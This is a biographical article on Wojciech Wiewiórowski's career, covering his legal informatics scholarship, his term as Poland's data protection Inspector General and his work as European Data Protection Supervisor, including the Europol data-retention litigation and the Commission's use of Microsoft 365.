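# Wojciech Wiewiórowski: from Polish data protection regulator to European Data Protection Supervisor

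## Legal informatics in Gdańsk and government IT in Warsaw, 1995–2010

Wojciech Wiewiórowski (born 1971) is a Polish lawyer who has been European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) since December 2019. The name EDPS refers both to the authority that oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle information about people and to the person who runs it. According to the EDPS's *The Supervisor*, an official profile, the European Parliament and the Council (the body that represents the member states) jointly appointed him for five years from 6 December 2019. That term ended in December 2024, but the EDPS homepage still named him as Supervisor in early December 2026. Kelber (2026), a former head of Germany's federal data protection authority, described his position as that of a caretaker, because Parliament and Council cannot agree on a second term or a successor. Wiewiórowski headed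 Poland's data protection authority from 2010 to 2014, before he went to Brussels. His earlier career in Gdańsk and Warsaw had more to do with databases than with privacy.

Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A name counts, and so does an electricity reading that someone can link to the person living at the address. Most of the difficulty is in defining "identifiable", and the limits of the term are in dispute. Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce zmiany RODO. Po pseudonimizacji nie będzie ochrony* (2026) reported that member states were negotiating over a narrower definition in September 2026. Under a European Commission proposal of November 2025, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it could reasonably be expected to use. "Processing" is equally broad. It covers collecting, storing, retrieving,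 sending and erasing data, according to the European Union's public guide to the office, *European Data Protection Supervisor*.

A data protection authority is an independent public body that checks whether organisations handle personal data lawfully. Each member state has its own, with power over companies and public offices in that country. An Inspector General, known by the Polish initials GIODO, headed Poland's authority until 2018. The EDPS does a similar job for the EU institutions under a separate law, Regulation 2018/1725, and the EDPS (2019) stated that its mission extends to the new policies those institutions develop. A patient whose file goes missing at a Gdańsk hospital complains to the Polish authority. A job applicant whose file goes missing at the European Commission raises it with the Commission first, then with the EDPS, and can challenge the EDPS's answer at the Court of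 Justice of the EU.

### The route to 2010

Much of the detail about Wiewiórowski's early career comes from his own answers, dated 18 June 2010, to the *Kwestionariusz dla kandydatów na stanowisko Generalnego Inspektora Ochrony Danych Osobowych (GIODO)* (2010). Three civil society groups (the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, INPRIS and Panoptykon) monitored Poland's selection of an Inspector General that year and asked the candidates to complete this questionnaire.

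Wiewiórowski graduated in law from the University of Gdańsk in 1995, with a master's thesis on protecting the Baltic Sea. His doctorate, in 2000, was on the separation of powers and the role of the courts in the United States. From 1996 to 2003 he also worked in legal publishing, first as an editor and then as a publisher at LEX, next at a company running portals for professionals, and finally as head of the internet desk at the Polish arm of Wolters Kluwer. His work included security policies, data protection rules and access rights for the publishers' websites. In his later academic articles he wrote about these issues rather than the subjects of his master's thesis and doctorate.

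In 2003 Wiewiórowski returned to the Gdańsk law faculty to run a legal informatics unit, which the University of Gdańsk's *Dr Wojciech Wiewiórowski appointed the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2019) describes as newly formed. Legal informatics covers both how lawyers use computers and how the law regulates computers. Wiewiórowski and a colleague, Grzegorz Wierczyński, wrote a textbook on the subject for lawyers and public administrators, *Informatyka prawnicza* ("Legal informatics"). It was published in 2006, and a second edition of 394 pages followed in 2008.

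Wiewiórowski's writing from those years also criticised badly drafted computer crime law. Poland's hacking provisions were loose enough to cover people who build cryptographic software or test systems for weaknesses, and he objected that the legislature had never meant to punish them. One 2009 paper had as its title the question of whether the Polish Information Processing Society was an organised criminal group.

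In February 2006 Wiewiórowski became an adviser in the political cabinet, or personal staff, of the deputy prime minister who ran the Ministry of the Interior and Administration. Apart from a few weeks at the prime minister's chancellery in 2007, he stayed at the ministry until September 2008, working under four politicians. The first, Ludwik Dorn, belonged to the conservative Law and Justice party, and the last, Grzegorz Schetyna, belonged to Civic Platform, which had beaten Law and Justice in the 2007 election. He kept his post after the change of government, which political cabinet staff are not usually expected to do. In October 2008 he became director of the ministry's informatisation department, which was responsible for moving state records and procedures onto computers. The European Commission's *Wojciech Wiewiórowski*, an official biography, adds that as director he represented Poland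 on the EU committee for making national administrations' systems work together.

Wiewiórowski told the monitoring groups that he had never belonged to a party, a trade union or an employers' organisation. On the same form, he disclosed two expert opinions written in 2004 for the parliamentary club of Law and Justice, then in opposition. One dealt with technological neutrality and interoperability, meaning that the state should not tie itself to one supplier's technology and that its systems should be able to exchange data. The other applied the neutrality principle to surveying and mapping rules. He added that his advice during the cabinet years had gone to the ministry's leadership and not to any party. These are a candidate's own statements, but he listed the Law and Justice work himself, and its topics were highly technical.

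Under professional experience in data protection, the form lists only Wiewiórowski's directorship, which he had then held for twenty months. It gives more space to teaching, including courses on data protection and computer law and over 70 lectures. As director he had worked for the government rather than the regulator, and had worked on amendments to the data protection act at every stage from first outline to Senate. In his slides for an insurance industry seminar in April 2010, *Krajowe Ramy Interoperacyjności i minimalne wymagania dla rejestrów publicznych* (2010), he noted that the government had criticised the president's original bill to amend the act, and that the ministry had written most of the criticism. Within months, parliament made him head of the authority that enforced the act.

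### One address, several registers

Wiewiórowski kept publishing in every later post. In 2019, while deputy to the EDPS, he submitted 23 publications, dated 2008–2019 in the application, for a habilitation, the Polish degree above a doctorate that qualifies a scholar for senior academic posts. The accompanying self-report, *Autoreferat „Prawne gwarancje zrównoważonego przetwarzania informacji w czasach Big Data”* ("Legal guarantees of sustainable information processing in the era of Big Data"), is the best guide to his work as a whole.

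It starts from a distinction that Wiewiórowski thinks lawyers constantly miss. Data are the values in the fields of a database. Information is data that someone has processed so that its meaning is visible and it becomes useful. The characters "17/4" in a field are data, and they become information when the reader knows that the field holds a flat number and whose flat it is. The distinction matters for working out what a public register discloses, because a value that reveals nothing about anyone in one file may reveal a good deal about a particular person when combined with another file. The self-report gives the example of smart electricity meters, whose readings are not in principle personal data but can easily become data about someone identifiable.

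The distinction also shaped a plan for the state's own records. According to Wiewiórowski's slides, Polish public bodies were running about 270 registers in 2010, under more than 150 statutes and as many regulations. Many held the same facts about the same people. Wiewiórowski objected to the popular remedy, which was to declare certain registers authoritative "reference registers" and let every other register exist only as a derivative of them. He argued that authority belongs to individual pieces of data and not to a register as a whole. In the slides, he defines reference data by four conditions: the data sit in a base resource, the law presumes them true, other registers call them up instead of copying them, and a change at the source carries through to everything downstream.

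An address illustrates the difference, though Wiewiórowski's own example of the same reasoning is the PESEL number, the personal identifier that every Polish resident has. Suppose a woman moves from Gdańsk to Warsaw. Under the population act (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2025), the population register, also called PESEL, contains the address at which she is officially registered as a permanent resident. The national taxpayer register, in operation since September 2011, takes some values from PESEL and adds others that PESEL lacks, including the address where the taxpayer lives. A city office that issues parking permits has entered her address separately, and after the move the three records contain different addresses.

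If PESEL is a reference register, its data override those in every other register. This gives the tax office the wrong place of residence for someone who is registered at her parents' flat but lives across town. If only particular data are authoritative, PESEL is authoritative for the registered address, while the taxpayer register can be authoritative for the place of residence, although it is derivative in other respects. The parking office should store no address. It keeps the PESEL number and the permit details, and fetches the registered address when it needs one. When she registers in Warsaw, only her PESEL entry changes, and the parking office sends its next letter to the new address.

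In its review of the plan for a successor to the PESEL system, the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI) pointed out that if every office could see the shared data, citizens would no longer have to report each change to each office and bring certificates to prove it. PTI also complained that the plan never defined the "state information infrastructure" it was supposed to serve. Wiewiórowski was trying to fill that gap.

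However, an error in an authoritative field spreads as efficiently as a correction, and the presumption of truth then works against the person the data concerns. The theory was also not quite settled in 2010. The April slides stated that data, not registers, are authoritative, but the next page repeated the rule that all other registers may exist only as secondary ones. By 2019, Wiewiórowski was attributing that rule to other scholars and rejecting it.

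Wiewiórowski reports that the idea went into the National Interoperability Framework, the government's common requirements for public IT systems. This is plausible, since the April 2010 slides show him working on the framework as the director responsible for it, but it reflects his position more than the theory's ability to persuade others. He traces the idea to a paper given in the Polish parliament in 2004, which had the same title as one of the two opinions for Law and Justice.

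### From open registers to personal profiles

Registers that share keys and hold consistent data are easier to run, and also easier to combine into a description of a person. Much of the later work deals with combining registers in this way. The main piece is a 69-page study from 2016, whose thesis is that information from public registers will end up in personal profiles. A profile here is the result of an automatic technique that assigns a person to a type in order to make decisions about them or predict their preferences and behaviour.

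Wiewiórowski reasons that data in public registers are public information, which EU law allows and encourages anyone to reuse, for profit or not. He concludes that unless a statute restricts access to a register, whoever obtains its contents will combine them with other available data. Land registers will be combined with planning records, the register of sole traders, published offers to sell debts and, for officials, asset declarations. A company can then add what it lawfully knows about its own customers and what people click on. Each step may be legal, and the result may be unintended.

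The forecast rests on legal analysis and, by the author's own account, makes little use of statistical methods. It is still plausible, and it came from someone who knew how the system worked. In April 2010 the ministry was preparing the outline of Poland's law on the reuse of public sector information, which the 2016 study names as the legal basis for the profiling.

In a 2011 lecture to insurers, *Zakres podmiotowy dostępu do rejestrów publicznych zawierających dane referencyjne*, Wiewiórowski, then Inspector General, examined draft banking rules that would allow a central register of bank and securities accounts. For a "Ms X", the register would list every account, the branch, the opening and closing dates, the co-owners and the PESEL number. Some thirty kinds of institution, including the Inspector General's own office, could consult it without asking a court. The lecture ended with a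 three-part test of whether any such measure is suited to its aim, necessary for that aim, and no more intrusive on privacy than it has to be.

The habilitation proposes privacy by design as the remedy, which means building data protection into a system from the start instead of adding it afterwards. Wiewiórowski wanted this to be the norm in both public and private systems, with the EU's reformed data protection law supplying the tools. He also argues that organisations must weigh the ethics of what they do with data, not just comply with the law. This follows from the profiling argument, since a chain of lawful steps can still have a bad result. But it is the least developed part of the self-report. Wiewiórowski does not say there who decides what ethics requires beyond the law, or what a regulator, whose orders need a legal basis, should do about an organisation that is compliant but unethical.

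When a public office uses cloud computing, it rents storage and processing from an outside provider, and someone has to decide who is responsible for the data. Wiewiórowski condensed the advice for such offices into ten commandments, nicknamed "the cloud-lover's decalogue", and presented them at conferences from Kyiv to Mexico.

The section titled "The dawn of artificial intelligence" cites one publication, a 2010 chapter Wiewiórowski wrote with the lawyer Grzegorz Sibiga on automating public authorities' decisions in individual cases. The rest of the section lists lectures, including one at Cambridge in 2017 on understanding the logic behind AI algorithms. The 2010 questionnaire also lists a 2008 conference paper on artificial intelligence "at the gates" of public administration. Wiewiórowski called AI the core of future research. His published record on it as of 2019 was early but thin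 for someone whose office, the EDPS, now presents itself as the EU's data protection and AI authority.

The count of 23 also makes the series look a little more substantial than it is. Seven of the items fall into three groups (two on profiling, three on the cloud, two on surveillance) that the author describes as similar in content, mostly Polish and English treatments of the same theme. Four others have a co-author.

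The University of Gdańsk (2021) announced in January 2021 that its council for legal sciences had awarded the degree. The council found the work original and of high quality, and said its main thesis had anticipated where technology law was heading. It singled out his "exceptionally intensive" conference activity, a fair description given that his list of talks has at least 366 entries, and valued his views more highly because they drew on practice as well as theory. The assessment comes from a congratulatory notice by his own faculty, but it reasonably describes what is distinctive about his work, since few scholars of public registers have also run the department responsible for them. He has continued his academic work as Supervisor. In October 2025 he signed *Recenzja pracy doktorskiej Pana mgra Pawła Hajduka* (2025), a review of another lawyer's doctoral thesis, as a university professor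 in Gdańsk's department of legal informatics.

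## Inspector General for Personal Data Protection in Poland, 2010–2014

The office that Wiewiórowski took over in 2010 could inspect almost any organisation in Poland and order it to delete data, but could not fine it for breaking the law. Its powers came from the 1997 data protection act, *Ustawa z dnia 29 sierpnia 1997 r. o ochronie danych osobowych*, published in Poland's official journal, Dziennik Ustaw. Under the act, the Sejm (the lower house of parliament) appointed the Inspector General with the Senate's consent. Candidates had to be Polish citizens living in Poland, with a law degree, suitable professional experience, no criminal record and "high moral authority".

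Inspectors served four-year terms, starting from the oath, and could serve no more than two. Only the Sejm, with the Senate's consent, could dismiss an Inspector, and only if the Inspector resigned, became permanently unable to do the job because of illness, broke the oath or was convicted of a crime. A minister could not legally remove an Inspector over an unwelcome order. Inspectors could not belong to a party or a trade union, or hold another job apart from a university professorship. Prosecutors needed the Sejm's permission to charge them with a crime.

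### The 2010 selection

The three civil society groups that sent Wiewiórowski their questionnaire in June 2010 were adapting an existing method. Two of them, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and INPRIS, belonged to a coalition that had monitored the election of constitutional judges since 2006. *Successful Monitoring of Candidates for Justices of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal*, an INPRIS press release from March 2010, credited the coalition's monitoring with the withdrawal of a candidate who had seemed to have the parliamentary majority's support. It added that parliament's own vetting had worked only because the press and the organisations got involved. This is the coalition's account of its own success, but the episode helps to explain why the groups tried the same method with the data protection post.

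In a form with 21 questions, the groups quoted the legal requirement of suitable experience and asked candidates to show how they met it. They also asked about publications, clients, lobbying, party ties and court cases. Wiewiórowski answered that he had never sought the post before and that the only court case against him, over a petty offence, had ended in acquittal. His work at the ministry had included the retention of telephone and internet records. He had also mediated disputes over internet domain names and, from 2006 to 2008, co-chaired a state commission on the affairs of the Polish Orthodox Church. None of the questions dealt with what a candidate would do in office. In Principle's short report on the appointment, *Wojciech Wiewiórowski named new data protection chief* (2010), mentions one plan, to address personal data on social networking sites.

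The Sejm appointed Wiewiórowski on 25 June 2010, a week after the date on his form. The *Uchwała w sprawie powołania Generalnego Inspektora Ochrony Danych Osobowych* (2010), the resolution of appointment, is a single sentence that does not record who nominated him, who his rivals were or how members voted. The groups had asked candidates who had supported them in any earlier bid for the post, but not who was supporting them this time. These documents therefore don't show which party wanted him in the job, which would have been worth knowing because he had advised politicians from both main parties.

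The term of the outgoing Inspector, Michał Serzycki, ended on 13 July. Wiewiórowski's term began on 4 August, according to his biography on the website of the analyst firm KuppingerCole. Under the act, an Inspector stayed in office until a successor took over, so Serzycki served for the three weeks in between.

### From complaint to order

While in office, Wiewiórowski wrote about subjects including biometrics, smart grids and cloud computing. If a warehouse worker complains that her employer makes staff clock in with a fingerprint, the Inspector's staff can enter the premises between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. They can question people, copy documents and examine the fingerprint reader and the system behind it. They then write a report, to which the employer can attach objections.

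The employer needs a legal ground for using the fingerprints. Dziennik Ustaw lists five: consent, a right or duty under the law, a contract with the person, a public task laid down by law, or a legitimate purpose that does not violate the person's rights. The data must also be adequate for their purpose. The act banned the use of certain sensitive data, including health and genetic code but not fingerprints, unless an exception applied. The dispute would therefore probably depend on adequacy, and on whether an employer needs a fingerprint to record when a shift starts.

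Under the act, an Inspector who finds a breach must order the employer to restore a lawful state of affairs. The order can require the employer to correct or delete data, secure them better, or stop sending them outside the European Economic Area. The employer can ask the Inspector to reconsider and, if that fails, go to an administrative court.

Other parts of the act were close to Wiewiórowski's academic interests. He had written for years about the state's overlapping registers, and as Inspector he kept a national register of personal data files. Organisations had to report their files to him, with exceptions for such things as invoicing and staff records, and anyone could consult the register. The act also limited population numbers such as PESEL to a person's sex and date of birth, a serial number and a check digit, and it banned hidden meanings in them.

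Another provision dealt with automated decisions, the subject of the chapter Wiewiórowski had written with Grzegorz Sibiga. Organisations could not finally settle a person's case solely by processing personal data on a computer. The law made exceptions for decisions made in concluding or performing a contract, if they granted what the person had asked for, and for decisions that another law allowed with safeguards. Anyone who received an unlawful automated decision could demand an individual review. The organisation then had to carry out the review or pass the matter to the Inspector, who would decide.

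### The fines that parliament dropped

Until March 2011, Poland's general law on administrative enforcement, which lets public bodies force people to carry out certain official decisions, did not cover the Inspector General's orders. A warehouse could therefore lose at every stage of a case over its fingerprint reader and still keep using it.

The act's criminal penalties were heavy on paper. Unlawful processing carried up to two years in prison, or three if the data were sensitive. Failing to register a file, or to tell people about their rights, carried up to a year. But only a criminal court could impose these penalties. The Inspector's role was to notify the law enforcement authorities and send them the evidence, and the office could not fine a company for failing to register a file.

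An early bill to amend the act, kept in the files of the Senat (the Polish Senate), would have introduced fines equivalent to €1,000 to €100,000 for organisations that ignored a final order. The Inspector would have set the amount based on the extent of the breach and the organisation's past compliance and finances. The amending act of 29 October 2010, published by Kancelaria Sejmu, left out these fines and instead made the Inspector an enforcement authority under the general law. Dziennik Ustaw dates the change to 7 March 2011. The law firm CMS told businesses in *New fining power for GIODO* that from 2011 the Inspector could impose fines for failing to comply with decisions.

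Those fines were coercive, meaning they pressured someone who was ignoring an order to comply. A company that obeyed paid nothing, however serious its original breach. The dropped fines would also have applied only to ignored orders, so neither version let the Inspector punish the breach itself. The new rules also did not apply to proceedings already under way on 7 March.

Parliament also strengthened the office by making it a crime to obstruct an inspection, punishable by up to two years in prison. The Inspector could now send formal interventions to public bodies and companies, which had to reply in writing within 30 days, and could propose new laws to the responsible authorities. People could withdraw their consent to the use of their data at any time. Inspectors had to carry a personal authorisation stating the scope and expected end date of the inspection.

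Wiewiórowski deserves only part of the credit for the enforcement power. A July 2010 committee version of the amendment, in the Senat's files, contained it before he took office in August. But he had worked on the amendment as a ministry director, so he had some influence on his future powers.

One of his early orders failed in court. In January 2011, the Inspector told a small partnership, named only as "I." in the published judgment, to correct the way it handled personal data. The decision relied on provisions of the act covering consent, informing people whose data had come from someone else, written documentation, staff authorisations and the registration of files. The firm sued, and the court that heard the case quashed the decision, barred its enforcement and ordered the Inspector to pay the firm 240 zloty in costs, according to the database of the NSA, Poland's Supreme Administrative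 Court. One defeat is not enough to judge a four-year term, but it shows that the firm had a real remedy and that the courts did not simply defer to the Inspector.

### Churches and secret services

The Inspector had much weaker powers over some of the country's most sensitive files. Dziennik Ustaw sets out an exception for the records that a legally recognised church keeps about its members for its own purposes. The Inspector could not rule on complaints about these records, enter the premises to examine them or order a correction, but could still demand explanations and question people.

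The exception was hard to apply to people who said they had left the Church, because the act had no test for membership. Suppose a man considers himself to have left the Catholic Church and wants his parish to record this beside his entry in the baptismal register. If he is still a member, the Inspector cannot give the parish an order. If he is not, the exception no longer covers his data, and the Inspector can treat the parish like any other organisation. Accepting the Church's own rules on membership would in effect let the Church decide whether the regulator could act against it, while applying a different test would mean that a state official was ruling on who was a Catholic.

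The exception also covered classified files, and data that five intelligence, security and anti-corruption services had gathered through covert work. The limits on inspections were looser for the police. An inspector could see data from covert police work, but only through a police representative, and could not order the deletion of anything officers had lawfully collected.

These rules mattered for telephone records, which Wiewiórowski had dealt with at the ministry. The Inspector could check how a telephone company stored its customers' call data and who had access to them. Once the Internal Security Agency had obtained the same data through covert work and put them in its own files, the Inspector could no longer inspect those files or rule on a complaint about them. This was a serious gap because people can change telephone companies but cannot choose their security service. The formal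 interventions introduced in 2011 helped somewhat, since the exceptions did not cover them. The Inspector could write to a diocese or a security service and was entitled to an answer within 30 days, but could not make either of them change anything.

### A second term of less than four months

As Inspector General, Wiewiórowski also represented Poland from 2010 in the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, according to KuppingerCole's biography. He was its vice-chair from February to November 2014. The EDPS also belonged to the Working Party, so Wiewiórowski had worked alongside the Brussels office for four years before he joined it. He also sat on the bodies that supervised data protection in several shared European systems and agencies, including the Schengen Information System, the police agency Europol, and Eurodac, the database of asylum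 seekers' fingerprints.

On 25 July 2014, the Sejm reappointed him Inspector General. The Sejm's *Uchwała w sprawie powołania Generalnego Inspektora Ochrony Danych Osobowych* (2014), like the 2010 resolution, omits the vote count. His first term ended in early August and his second began on 29 August. He stayed in office between the terms under the same rule that had kept Serzycki in office, much as he has stayed on in Brussels since 2024.

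Wiewiórowski's second term could have lasted until August 2018, but he left on 18 December 2014 to become Assistant Supervisor, the deputy to the EDPS. The rule that kept an Inspector in office after a term ended did not cover one who left mid-term, so Poland had no Inspector General for the next four months. Civil society groups again questioned the candidates. One candidate, the constitutional lawyer Wróblewski, listed his work for the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in *Obywatelski Monitoring Kandydatur na Stanowisko Generalnego Inspektora Ochrony Danych Osobowych* (2015). The post went to Edyta Bielak-Jomaa, who took office on 22 April 2015. Wróblewski has headed the successor authority since January 2024.

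## Assistant Supervisor, Supervisor and the 2020–2024 strategy

Wiewiórowski spent his first five years in Brussels as deputy to Giovanni Buttarelli, an Italian who became EDPS at the same time. The European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which hears and ranks candidates for the office, had chosen the two together. Cornelia Ernst, an MEP from the left-wing GUE/NGL group, welcomed the choice but had reservations about the transparency of the selection. Their term began on 4 December 2014, two weeks before Wiewiórowski left his post in Warsaw. In a statement reproduced in BIIA's *EDPS Wojciech Wiewiórowski has been confirmed as the European Data Protection Supervisor*, he recalled that they drew up a strategy in their first hundred days. It aimed to adapt data protection to digital technology, build partnerships around the world and open "a new chapter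 for EU data protection".

Buttarelli died on 20 August 2019. Under Regulation 2018/1725, his deputy, Wiewiórowski, took over for the remaining fifteen weeks or so of their joint term, as the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2019/2071* (2019) records. Applications for the next term had closed on 16 May, so Wiewiórowski had applied while Buttarelli was still in office.

### The 2019 appointment

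The Council of the European Union's *Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a note to member states' ambassadors, lists the steps that followed. On 30 October the Commission sent Parliament and the Council a shortlist of three: Wiewiórowski, Yann Padova from France and Endre Szabó from Hungary. Coreper, the committee of ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions, heard them on 20 November and held a secret ballot two days later. Each delegation gave three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. Wiewiórowski received 62 points, Padova 44 and Szabó 32, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Wojciech Wiewiórowski, Member States’ favourite candidate*. Those totals match 23 complete ballots, so at least 16 delegations ranked him first.

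LIBE questioned each candidate for 45 minutes on 25 November and voted the next morning. Wiewiórowski won 36 votes, Padova 25 and Szabó 3. Padova's total comes from Parliament's announcement, quoted in Statewatch's *MEPs choose Wiewiórowski to be the EU’s data protection watchdog*, and also appears in Agence Europe's *Wojciech Wiewiórowski to be next European Data Protection Supervisor*. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported 26, but the official figure is the better one. Both institutions preferred the same candidate, so they had nothing to negotiate. They signed the appointment on 5 December, without naming a new deputy.

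At the hearing, LIBE members complained that the Commission often ignored the EDPS. Wiewiórowski replied that the office had to show its power "with real enforcement" of existing rules before it could make a case for more. He also wanted it to give technical and organisational advice alongside legal opinions. He called artificial intelligence a marketing notion that regulators first had to define. He thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since May 2018, could cover much of it, although the transparency of algorithms might need separate rules. Peter Hustinx, a former EDPS, told IAPP to expect "basic continuity".

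### Powers and limits

Regulation 2018/1725 makes the Supervisor both an adviser and a regulator. As an adviser, Wiewiórowski gives opinions on draft EU laws that affect personal data, which lawmakers are free to disregard. As a regulator, he can investigate an EU institution, order it to change or stop how it handles personal data, and suspend the flow of data to recipients outside the EU. As in his Polish post, he can impose fines only for disobeying an order. The regulation caps his fines on EU institutions at €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. These sums are trivial for the Commission, so compliance with his orders depends on the institutions' willingness to obey and on the courts.

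Europol, the EU's police agency, had its own data protection rules. The EDPS (2022) explained in an FAQ that it could order Europol to correct or erase data but could not fine the agency.

### The strategy of June 2020

Wiewiórowski set out his plans for the term in the EDPS's *Shaping a Safer Digital Future* (2020). He wrote it during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic and worried that people would get used to emergency surveillance. One of his commitments was to list the measures that EU institutions had introduced during the crisis, separate those the emergency had only sped up from those that were new, and treat the new ones as temporary.

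That commitment belongs to the first of the strategy's three pillars, foresight, which is about understanding technology before institutions depend on it. Wiewiórowski also promised reports on emerging technologies and a short online course for all new EU staff, which he wanted to become compulsory.

The second pillar, action, contains most of the enforcement plans. The EDPS would use its powers against EU websites and apps that let outside companies track visitors, and publish standard information about data breaches. It would monitor how Europol used data analytics and AI. It would also try to rely less on monopoly suppliers of software, help other institutions do the same, and explore open source alternatives. Wiewiórowski had been concerned since 2004 about dependence on a single supplier.

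Solidarity, the third pillar, covers the energy that data processing consumes and people who are poorly placed to defend themselves, such as refugees, children and workers whose shifts an algorithm decides. Its commitments are worded more loosely than those of the first two pillars. The office promised to "engage in the debate" on sharing privately held data for the public good and to encourage a longer view of data protection's future. Such promises were too vague for anyone to judge at the end of 2024 whether the office had kept them.

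Wiewiórowski supported a moratorium rather than a ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces. It would have covered faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals. The aim was to allow "an informed and democratic debate" before the technology spread.

### Europol and the data of uninvolved people

Police forces in member states send Europol large datasets to analyse. A copy of a drug trafficker's phone, for example, might contain messages from accomplices and from the trafficker's dentist. Europol could process data only about people with an established link to crime, such as suspects and witnesses, so it was allowed to process the accomplices' messages but not the dentist's. But its analysts could not tell them apart until they had gone through the file. The EDPS calls this sorting "data subject categorisation".

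The office opened an inquiry into Europol on 30 April 2019, under Buttarelli. In September 2020 Wiewiórowski formally admonished Europol for storing large volumes of unsorted data. Europol moved the files to a separate, more secure environment but set no adequate time limit for keeping them. On 3 January 2022 he ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months and erase whatever it had not sorted by then. The EDPS (2022) allowed twelve months for the files Europol already held. Europol also had to report on its progress every three months for a year.

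Europol objected that the order would damage its ability to analyse complex datasets for national police. Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, called the potential risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Wiewiórowski's office answered that six months was enough to extract anything critical. Europol's worry had some basis, since Wiewiórowski himself said that analysis and extraction often took years. But the dentist's right would not protect him if it lapsed whenever the police had too much data to read.

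Member states considered the data crucial to their investigations, and the French presidency of the Council prepared a legal way to keep it, as reported in Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol’s new mandate*. On 8 June 2022, halfway through the twelve months, Parliament and the Council amended the Europol regulation. Two transitional articles, 74a and 74b, gave Europol a new period for sorting its existing data and, under certain conditions, let it use unsorted data received before 28 June 2022 to support an ongoing criminal investigation.

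On 16 September 2022, Wiewiórowski asked the EU's courts to annul both articles. The EDPS (2022) said the articles threatened its independence and undermined legal certainty for the people in the files. In his view, lawmakers had retroactively legalised the practice he had found unlawful and in effect cancelled his order.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case on 6 September 2023 without deciding whether the articles were valid. The treaties let member states and the main EU institutions challenge any EU law, but the EDPS must show, as a company or private person would, that a law directly concerns it. *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, sets out the judges' reasoning. Lawmakers had changed the rules that Wiewiórowski supervised but not his supervisory powers.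 He could not rely on his own order, because an administrative decision cannot affect legislation. The articles also left Europol some discretion, so their consequences for the EDPS were not automatic.

Wiewiórowski appealed. On 8 May 2025, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona supported him in a non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice. The Advocate General argued that the EDPS had shown convincingly how the articles could affect its legal position, as Riehle reported in *AG* (2025), and proposed sending the case back for a decision on the substance.

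The Court of Justice ruled against him on 17 November 2026, holding that this law did not directly affect the EDPS's own legal position. The EDPS can still sue if it shows that a law does so. The headline of *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (Baldari, 2026), that the EDPS cannot challenge EU laws, therefore goes a little too far. The judges left open whether the 2022 articles are lawful and whether Europol's use of the data respects fundamental rights.

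Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a commentary on a Swedish digital rights site, objected that the Court had overlooked the purpose of the office. The EDPS had complained that its order no longer had any effect, and the Court answered that the EDPS had lost no formal powers. The Court had some reason for caution, because a regulator able to sue over every law that reversed its decisions would gain power over elected lawmakers. The result is still hard on the people whose data was at issue, because Parliament and the Council, which had an automatic right to bring the case, had passed the law themselves, and member states had wanted the data kept.

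A new dispute over Europol's data processing began in 2026. Reporters from *Computer Weekly*, *Correctiv* and *Solomon* obtained internal Europol documents and spoke to former senior officials about two systems, the Computer Forensics Network and a tool known as the Pressure Cooker. The first reportedly held phone records, financial transactions, location data and identity documents, including those of people not suspected of a crime. The documents described weak password management and poor records of who had viewed which data. In July 2026 the migration campaign group Front-Lex complained to the EDPS and asked for a ban on unlawful processing at Europol, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026).

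Oren (2026) reported in *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* that the EDPS had opened a fact-finding investigation by November. The EDPS had not established any new violation. Europol said the allegations misrepresented how it worked. It said it had approached the EDPS on its own initiative about its systems' compliance, and that it was adding safeguards while moving to a new forensic environment.

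In June 2026 the Commission proposed doubling Europol's staff and widening its data powers, according to *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026). If lawmakers agree, the Supervisor will have more to inspect but no better way to defend its orders against later laws that override them.

### The Commission's use of Microsoft 365

The other large enforcement case also dates back to 2019, when the EDPS began an action over EU institutions' contracts with software suppliers. In its 2020 Schrems II judgment, the Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. In May 2021 Wiewiórowski opened an investigation into the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, a package of email, document and meeting software. The investigation was meant to check whether the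 Commission had followed earlier recommendations (EDPS 2024).

On 8 March 2024 Wiewiórowski decided that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken Regulation 2018/1725 in several ways. He ordered the Commission to halt the unlawful data flows and renegotiate its contracts with Microsoft, and gave it until 9 December to show that it complied. Both the Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*. The case was awkward for the Commission because it proposes the EU's data protection laws.

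The Commission submitted its compliance report on 6 December 2024, the day after Wiewiórowski's term expired, so he handled the rest of the case as a caretaker. The Commission wrote about further measures on 3 July 2025. In a letter of 11 July, published by the EDPS (2025), Wiewiórowski noted that his staff had met regularly with the Commission's IT department, lawyers and data protection officer. On 28 July, the EDPS announced in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) that the infringements were over.

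By then the Commission had specified who could receive personal data outside the EU and for what purposes, and had given Microsoft and its subcontractors binding instructions. Data could leave the European Economic Area only for countries named in the amended contract. The EDPS (2025) stated that each transfer had to be legally based on either an adequacy decision (a finding that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does) or an exception for important reasons of public interest.

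This was a real result, and Wiewiórowski achieved it without imposing a fine, but it had weaknesses. Some of the measures the EDPS accepted were scheduled but not yet carried out. The technical safeguards reduced the chance of data reaching countries without an adequacy decision but did not rule it out. The Commission, which was the institution under investigation, also adopts the adequacy decisions that determine which countries count as safe.

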